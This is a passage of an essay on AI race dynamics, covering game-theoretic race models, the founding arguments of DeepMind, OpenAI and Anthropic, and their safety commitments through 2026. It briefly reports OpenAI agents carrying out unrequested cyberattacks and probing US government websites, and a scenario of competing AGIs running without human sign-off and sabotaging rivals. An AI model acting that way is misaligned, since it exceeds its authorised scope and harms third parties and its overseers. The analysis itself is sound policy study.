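The second team does better by overtaking the leader when *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*, where *s* is the leader's safety, Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. If the leader is any safer than Δ/*e*, the second team will overtake it, and the leader gains nothing by being less safe than that. It therefore chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

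A team's lead is its head start divided by the time full precautions would take. If they take ten months, a team three months ahead has a lead of 0.3. If enmity is 0.5 and this team takes every precaution, its rival can overtake with a safety level of almost 0.7, which is worth more to the rival than the 0.5 it would get from the leader's success. To remove this incentive, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.6. The rival would then have to go down to 0.3 to overtake, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). The chance of disaster is then 40%. If enmity is 1, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

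| Lead | Disaster if enmity is 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The stronger team wins in every case, so giving up safety doesn't change who wins. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the outcome is worth 0.6 to the leader and 0.3 to its rival. If both could commit to full safety, it would be worth 1 and 0.5. But when enmity is 1, the rival gets nothing either way and has no reason to sign such an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues summed up their advice as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs" and recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

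### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters more than willingness to take risks. The risk always falls as *µ* rises, so Armstrong and colleagues suggested favouring kinds of AI research in which cutting corners saves little time.

They worked out the risk in three situations: teams know nobody's capability, even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. With *µ* set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

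| Teams | Enmity | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the best two. When *n* teams know everyone's capability, that gap averages *µ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. Extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If *µ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

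The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing all choose the same moderate level of safety, whereas a leader who sees a rival close behind knows that being careful could lose it the race. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than the alternatives, but at low enmity it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as the first two rows show. Their summary that danger increases the more teams know is therefore too simple.

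They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because the researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results and study one another's releases, which is closer to the situation in the last column.

The model also shows a drawback of Hanson's advice to keep competitors close together. A smaller lead makes the winner less safe, so following the advice lowers the risk that one project dominates but raises the risk of a disaster.

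### Does safety always cost speed?

These results depend on three assumptions: more safety always means less speed, there is a single winner, and a disaster harms everyone equally. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn relied on the first assumption when they cited the model. They warned that developers in a race would spend less on safety research, refuse delays for installing and testing controls, and avoid controls that use a lot of computing power.

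Some precautions don't slow development. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong thread about the paper, a commenter pointed out that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all in the real world. Training chatbots on people's preferences is partly an example, since it also makes them more useful. Teams in a race have no reason to skip this kind of work, but they are still under pressure to skip precautions that only slow them down.

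In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled companies that each divide their resources between safety and speed, which raises a company's chance of being first. If the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts more into speed and the risk rises, as in the 2013 model. Beyond a certain market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well try to win.

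Two findings by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are less expected. With few competitors, giving each company more resources can reduce the risk, so limits on computing power could backfire. And if one company convincingly commits to caution, its rivals should slow down too. In the 2013 model, a leader that took more care than its lead allowed would lose to a more careless team. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead treat finishing first as a matter of chance, so a small cut in safety never guarantees victory.

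Competition is only part of the reason AI companies hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides this pressure into impatience for future income, the risk a company imposes on others, and the contest to be first. A merger would end the contest without making the merged company more patient.

### A race without a winner

Leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, and none has yet won for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such companies. Each can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed, and earns more when its own technology improves and less when its rival's does. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a company at full speed. While the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits.

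If racing carries little risk, the companies race. If the risk is high, constant racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels of risk, racing is stable, but so is "pacing", in which the companies advance no faster than safety does. Under pacing, each company holds back because it knows that if it speeds up, its rival will too.

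In one of their examples from this middle range, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader then earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, even though both companies would do better if both slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If safety advances half as fast as a racing company, a company that hides its progress for six months can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work over a rival that moves only as fast as safety does. They suggested that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their unreleased systems.

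In *Racing to the Precipice*, information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Teams choose their level of safety once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to judge how much risk they must take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so they can also use information to catch a rival cheating. This seems closer to the real industry, where companies revise their plans every few months, although a final sprint might leave no time to respond. A weakness of their model is that safety advances at the same rate however little the companies spend on it.

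*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites the 2013 model, warns that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a race between the two countries could therefore sustain itself.

### Who suffers from a disaster

Researchers have also studied a race in which a careless company harms only itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose "Safe" or "Unsafe" in each round. Unsafe always earns more in that round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose all its winnings at the end. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and players don't know which round will be the last. Language models played more extreme strategies than people did.

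In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind chose the Unsafe option more often, and players responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain their choices. This fits the 2013 model, in which the second team can win only by being less careful than the leader. But the players were not risking anyone's life, so the experiment is weak evidence about what the head of an AI company would do.

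*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that if a disaster would harm everyone, and the harm is the same whoever causes it, the harm cancels out when each side compares winning with losing, so only the fear of coming second affects the choice. In the terms of the 2013 model, if either side's AI has the same chance *p* of killing everyone, winning is worth 1 − *p* and losing is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*), so winning is better however close *p* is to 1.

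This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody builds the AI. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from 2026, puts it back in. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to cooperate. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and that each side has an equal chance of winning if both build. The value to one side is then:

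| What happens | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| It pauses and its rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, pausing is better if the rival also pauses, but building is still better if it doesn't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will chase rabbits if they don't trust one another. With these values, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster were only as bad as winning is good, that would happen at 50%.

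A commenter replied that the people in charge might value winning much more than this, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age, and that would raise the threshold. Both sides also have to believe the danger is real, and each needs a way to check that the other has paused.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a passage quoted in the post that any agreement would be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break away. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety" and that a tight race between democratic and authoritarian countries was the greatest danger. The 2013 model partly supports him, because a longer lead allows more safety. But this holds only if the leader uses its lead to improve safety and its efforts to get ahead don't make its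 rival hurry too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that those efforts would make the rival hurry, and that racing is therefore against a country's own interest.

### Does talk of a race help cause one?

Some people who worried about an AI race also worried about discussing it publicly. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post that cites the 2013 model, recommended work on treaties, verification and international institutions. It also included a friend's objection that if governments heard about AI arms races, they might take AI more seriously and start racing sooner, leaving less time for safety work. One reader questioned the author's decision to publish the idea while asking whether anyone should discuss it publicly.

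The author answered that two private conversations had preceded the post, and that the general view was that posting on LessWrong would do more good than harm. Another reader pointed out that the post was hardly a campaign to reach governments. The author was not sure that telling governments would be bad, since they might restrain a "Wild West" of private developers, but wanted careful agreement before anyone tried.

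Some evidence already suggested that silence would not help much. The post quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed an intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the American government would not prevent the creation of AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Once they took the technology seriously, they thought of a race without a game theorist suggesting it.

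In a true prisoner's dilemma, talk about a race changes nothing, because each side builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, but in a stag hunt those expectations decide the result. In the example with a 20% chance of disaster, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to pause, and build otherwise. If commentators keep saying that the other side will never stop, they could push that estimate below 44% and lead each country to start the race it had hoped to avoid. Hostile talk could also raise enmity. In the 2013 model, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 when the lead is 0.3 increases the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

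Race arguments have been useful to opponents of regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who described how fear of losing a technological contest with China strengthens the claim that stricter rules would weaken the United States. AI companies have used similar arguments to explain why they build AI. But people also talk about races that are already under way, so finding race talk alongside a race doesn't show how much the talk contributes to it.

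The best reply to the objection is that rivals can't agree to avoid a danger they don't know about, and nobody can negotiate inspections or a joint project without telling governments why they are necessary. This is a good reason to discuss races openly. But *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objects to calling races inevitable, and the reply doesn't justify that. A government that hears only that its rival will build AI regardless has no reason to ask whether the rival would be willing to stop.

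## How DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic argued for building

The founders of DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021) all thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous, and decided to build it. They expected to be more careful than whoever would otherwise build it first, or to make other developers more careful.

Three kinds of evidence connect these companies to the early lists and blogs. Documents from the time record what the founders knew and argued, but not always the reasons for their decisions. A founder's later testimony can supply those reasons, but memory and self-interest can distort it. The weakest evidence is a resemblance between two arguments, because people often reach the same idea independently, as the West Point cadets did with the idea of a race.

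### DeepMind

DeepMind has the most direct tie to the early communities, because Shane Legg belonged to them before he co-founded the company. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. He then moved to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer.

Legg had already told Yudkowsky's readers in 2008 that a group would matter only if it was first. In an interview posted on LessWrong in June 2011, less than a year after DeepMind began, he called AI the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He also doubted that anyone could make a machine safe before understanding how it would work. These documents from the time show that he took the danger seriously and had a reason to build anyway, but they are not evidence that Hassabis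 or the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, shared his reasoning.

The community also helped DeepMind find funding. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, in August 2010. The investor Peter Thiel was a major donor to the institute, and Cade Metz of the *New York Times* reported in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Thiel at an event in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis has recalled that he talked to Thiel about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel's firm then invested. The accounts of the meeting come from later testimony and reporting. They agree with each other but give little evidence of why Thiel wanted to invest.

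Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, also invested, and his reasons are better documented. In May 2011 he discussed the Singularity Institute by phone with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the published transcript and emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn put the chance of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits and said the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He thought the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and knew of between two and five.

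Tallinn did not mention DeepMind in the exchange, so it is evidence of his general view and not of a particular investment. In later interviews he said he invested in AI companies partly to have a voice on safety inside them. Together, the exchange and the interviews are good evidence that the Singularity Institute's warnings influenced one of DeepMind's early backers.

The same emails contain the main objection to Tallinn's strategy. Two weeks after calling for more groups, he asked Karnofsky to imagine several teams with competing AGIs, and suggested that each team would be under "enormous strategic pressure" to make its AGI the most powerful, keep it running without waiting for people, and sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless person to switch on such a system would probably win. Neither asked whether funding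 another team would add to the pressure.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a price that newspapers put at between $400 million and $650 million. According to press reports, the founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology, and Hassabis later said that Google had also agreed not to use it for military purposes. These conditions show that the founders tried to keep some control after the sale, but outsiders have never been able to check how much they kept, because nobody has published the contract and Google never named the board's members. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.

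### OpenAI's founding emails

OpenAI's founders left a fuller record, because Elon Musk later sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages the lawsuit and the company made public. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

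A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He wanted five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use the technology when the right use was unclear. In November he planned to require the board's consent before the laboratory released anything that might endanger humanity. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, Altman promised to "aggressively support all regulation".

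Altman's first message has the same form as Yudkowsky's case for building AI before nanotechnology. Both argue that nobody can prevent a dangerous technology, so the best hope is for the right people to get ahead. The resemblance alone doesn't show that the founders had read work from the community, but there is stronger evidence that they had. Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in early 2015. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says both men met Bostrom at least once that year.

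The emails also show that an argument from the community reached the founders. On 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published a blog post, "Should AI Be Open?", criticizing its plan to share its research. Alexander had written on LessWrong as Yvain, the name under which he questioned Yudkowsky in 2008. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent the post to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues.

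Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within an hour. He used the lists' vocabulary to summarize the worry that, if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should share the benefits. Musk replied "Yup". Alexander's post may not have changed their plans, because Altman had already written in June that they would discuss which work to publish.

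The most direct claim of influence came in February 2023, when Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, helped DeepMind to get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew about that decision first-hand as a founder of OpenAI. His claim about DeepMind is second-hand, though it fits Metz's report. He may have exaggerated, since he was also teasing a critic who by then thought companies like OpenAI were likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky's name does not appear in the published emails of 2015 and 2016.

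DeepMind appears often in the emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* concludes that DeepMind's success was probably a major reason for founding OpenAI, which seems right. The early communities thus influenced OpenAI partly by helping to create the rival its founders feared.

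### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company worried that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

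A company that kept such a promise would reduce the pressure to cut corners. The promise amounts to a merger on the leader's terms, and Armstrong and colleagues had recommended mergers in their race model five years earlier. Nothing in the Charter indicates that OpenAI took the idea from them.

The wording left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values, how careful the rival was, and how close it was to success, with the details to be settled case by case. OpenAI would have the most reason to doubt a rival's values when it was about to lose to that rival. Another clause of the Charter also made it less likely that OpenAI would step aside. In it, OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affects society. If OpenAI succeeded in staying there, it would have no occasion to step aside.

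OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay from February 2023. The promise is missing from Altman's (2026) *Our principles*, which Desmarais (2026) compared with the Charter in *OpenAI just changed its principles*. Altman instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He said he would be open about when and why the company's principles changed, but didn't explain why the earlier promise was missing.

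OpenAI has never announced that it was applying the promise. In September 2026 its head of global affairs said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Altman told Oreskovic that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). But sharing safety work with rivals is much less than ceasing to compete with them.

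The trigger in OpenAI's Charter may be close. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a harder test than the Charter's and a shorter period than its two years. But the forecast covers the whole industry, and OpenAI could fairly answer that no single competitor has a better-than-even chance of getting there first.

### Anthropic and the need for frontier models

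Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. The company gave its reasons in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It expected AI to have an effect comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within a decade, but wrote that "we aren't confident it will go well".

Anthropic gave two reasons for building large models. The first was that some safety methods work only on capable models. A weak model can't usefully criticize its own answers, for example, so researchers can't use it to test a method that relies on such criticism. The second was that some dangers may appear only in capable models, since a system has to understand people fairly well before it can deceive them. Anthropic concluded that safety researchers needed models that were among the most advanced in existence.

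Anthropic admitted that safety research on large models involved a difficult trade-off. The research could speed up dangerous technology, but too much caution could leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's. Anthropic said that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public until the gap between Claude and other companies' products had narrowed. If it turned out that nobody could make advanced AI safe, the company planned to collect the evidence and warn the world.

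*The Checklist*, a later plan by an Anthropic researcher, states more plainly that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, so a shortage of computing power or a failed training run would also set back safety. By this reasoning, nearly anything that keeps the company competitive can count as safety work.

The argument shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not necessarily that they need to build another one. They could work inside existing companies, as Anthropic's founders had tried at OpenAI, or study those companies' models from outside, as METR does. Outsiders depend on permission, which a company can withdraw. But if existing companies would grant enough access, the case for a new one would depend on its influence over the others.

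Amodei's contact with the early communities is unusually well documented, and he mostly disagreed with them. In the 2011 phone call with Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn compared AI safety to defusing a bomb, and Amodei said he worried the whole comparison might be "completely off". He said there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and what they thought would defuse it might set it off. He thought Google or Facebook could soon produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems, and wondered whether the institute's work would still be relevant.

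Amodei thus knew the Singularity Institute's case ten years before he founded Anthropic, and he doubted that anyone could plan for machines so poorly understood. *Core views on AI safety* addresses that doubt by proposing to build the machines and study them. The call is good evidence that he had encountered the community's ideas, but not that they led him to start a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls entering AI in 2014 to speed up medical research and coming to understand the risks soon afterwards. Tallinn is a second connection, since he led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

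### The argument the companies share

The three companies differed in structure and emphasis, but their reasons fit together as one argument:

1. Nobody can stop the development of AGI.
2. Whether it goes well depends on who builds it and how.
3. Safety researchers need to work with the most capable systems.
4. A careful developer at the front can influence the rest.
5. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding a competitor.

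So careful people should build AGI, and should be among the leaders.

Every premise has a precedent in the earlier debates:

| Premise | A company's version | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altman in 2015: stopping AI is almost certainly impossible | Vinge in 1993 and Yudkowsky in 2000 |
| 2 | Amodei: the size of the risk depends on builders' and societies' choices | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* |
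| 3 | OpenAI: its best safety work came from its most capable models | Legg in 2008 and Goertzel in 2010 |
| 4 | OpenAI: advocacy without leading technology is not enough | Legg in 2008 |
| 5 | Amodei: Anthropic's record supports its strategy | Shulman in 2008, on beating someone more reckless |

Legg is the only person in this history who appears in both the early debates and the companies, so the earlier arguments mostly just resemble those of OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2008 Yudkowsky thought that builders had to understand safety before they started. The companies rejected this and sided with Legg and Goertzel, who thought people would learn by building. The documented influence of Yudkowsky and Bostrom is stronger on the founders' fears than on how they responded to them.

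Amodei later weakened the third premise as it applied to the period when Anthropic first relied on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He wrote that studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If so, access to the best models of 2023 was worth less to safety research than *Core views on AI safety* implied. Anthropic could answer that it had to be near the front in 2023 to be there in 2026, when the models had become informative. On that view, its early models were mainly an investment in a later position, which resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause near the end.

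### Each careful builder adds a competitor

Critics of the fifth premise can cite the history of these labs. Tallinn and Thiel helped start DeepMind. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that Google, by then DeepMind's owner, would not be first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to do better, and Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were therefore racing each other to build a superintelligence that would not. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise blames the split between OpenAI and Anthropic for a race towards ever more powerful models.

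In 2017, OpenAI's desire to be first and safe turned into a plan to outspend Google. In July, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, compared with OpenAI's 600. He wrote in the same email that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI had to produce the best results in the field every year, increase its processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Nine days later Greg Brockman, another founder, proposed to Musk that the nonprofit become a for-profit company the following year.

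*Timeline of AI safety* describes OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 as the trigger for an "arms race" among AI companies. Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved without a challenger. It already had the researchers and the chips, and its scientists had published the design ChatGPT relies on. But Google had not released a comparable chatbot, and it hurried to do so after ChatGPT came out.

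A hypothetical example shows what the fifth premise requires. Suppose that the existing companies have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful company joins them, with a one in four chance of finishing first. The total risk then depends on its own risk and on what its arrival does to the others:

| The others' risk after the newcomer joins | Total if the newcomer's own risk is 10% | Total if it is 20% |
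|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 25% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 32.5% | 35% |

If the newcomer's risk is 10%, joining helps as long as it raises the others' risk to no more than about 37%. If the race makes the newcomer less careful and its risk rises to 20%, that limit falls to about 33%. Joining helps most when the others copy the newcomer's precautions, because they are three times as likely to finish first.

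The case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on its influence over competitors. In *Anthropic*, notes on the essay *Core views on AI safety*, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive on AI risk, partly because it didn't discuss whether other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research. Matuschak's first objection, however, was that the essay left out the incentives of founders, investors and employees, who would all face strong pressure to go faster.

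Amodei's reply is that a company can adopt good practices that competitors then have to match, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this doesn't mean building safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. When people turn down other companies for Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which practice attracted them. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

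In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed with a similar framework in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order of events gives some independent support to Amodei's account, though governments were also asking companies for such policies at the time.

Amodei concedes part of the objection, writing that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but he doesn't estimate how much the company has sped up the field, so readers can't compare that effect with the safety it has encouraged. He adds that a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it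 came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI has treated additional competitors as a safeguard. In 2016 Brockman wrote to Musk that, if a journalist asked about putting powerful AI into many hands, he planned to say that many systems with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI still argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Hanson had given similar advice in 2008. Having many competitors is a good answer to the fear of one company ruling the world, but it doesn't help with accidents, which become more likely when rivals are closely matched.

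### What the companies had done by late 2026

In the 2023 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that commitments by one company made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. Much of the new approach consists of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which the company publishes in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Competition thus changed the policy of a careful company, which supports Matuschak's point about incentives.

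In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and METR began assessing its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that AI assistance had nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving.

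Anthropic announced further steps on 30 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, held back full internal use of another model, and recently paused general release of new frontier models. The delay allowed it to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

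Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while Amodei's recommended period would give a year or more.

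Even 12 weeks overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model. A 14-day wait sets research back only a little over two days if the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, and a week if it doubles the speed. Amodei called the measure a first small step and said the period might grow. For now, its main value may be that outside evaluators can check whether the company keeps to it. The six-week delay in training is a larger sacrifice.

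OpenAI has also stopped work at times, but in response to accidents. In September it paused training of its latest models after its agents behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. This was the second such pause in three months, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

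OpenAI's written commitments have become vaguer. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traces the change to 2024, when OpenAI cut the statement to a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. The wording of a mission statement is weak evidence of how a company behaves. The loss of the promise to step aside matters more, because that promise committed OpenAI to a specific action.

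OpenAI now says it wants limits that would also bind its rivals. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company supports an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary. The same document lists building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and the company believes AI may be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028. In the November 2026 statement, it proposed "evolving limits" on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become, and proof of sufficient safeguards before each new level of ability. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The criticism is fair as long as nobody has set the first limit or decided who may raise it.

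Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked every frontier laboratory to make the same commitment. In May 2015, Altman justified starting a laboratory by saying that people almost certainly could not stop AI. If that were still true, a promise never to build superintelligence would be pointless unless every other developer able to build it made and kept the same promise.

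## What donors paid for

AI companies can raise money by promising profits, but people who wanted to make AI safe depended mostly on gifts. Donors first paid for an attempt to build a superintelligence, then for research on making one safe, and more recently for campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Some donors, including Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, also invested in DeepMind.

### A budget for the Singularity

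In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated that it would take about $100,000 to get started, with $300,000 available so that the project could survive for three years. This would pay for two programmers, one to write a new programming language and Yudkowsky himself to work on the AI. He also guessed what larger sums would buy:

| Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a nonprofit |
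| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects |
| About $10 million | Full-time development teams, writers and conferences |
| $100 million to $1 billion | The whole way to the Singularity, perhaps before a nanowar |

He warned that even the number of zeros might be wrong.

Yudkowsky ruled out venture capital because investors would probably insist on keeping the design private, and by the time the company went public "the planet will probably have fried". He hoped that the Singularity would become a popular cause among Silicon Valley millionaires, and wanted at least one donor rich enough that funding would no longer be a concern. He wrote that even charities that ask the public for small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors.

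He also described a nightmare in which the AI is almost ready to run and the funders on the board, who had thought the Singularity sounded cool, lose their nerve. He said in 2008 that the AI he was planning in those years would have wiped out humanity, so a nervous board might have been the last safeguard.

### The change of aim

The Singularity Institute became a tax-exempt charity in April 2001. In the announcement, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI. The institute wrote on its website that it existed to "accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". When a LessWrong reader later asked about that sentence, the institute replied that it was out of date.

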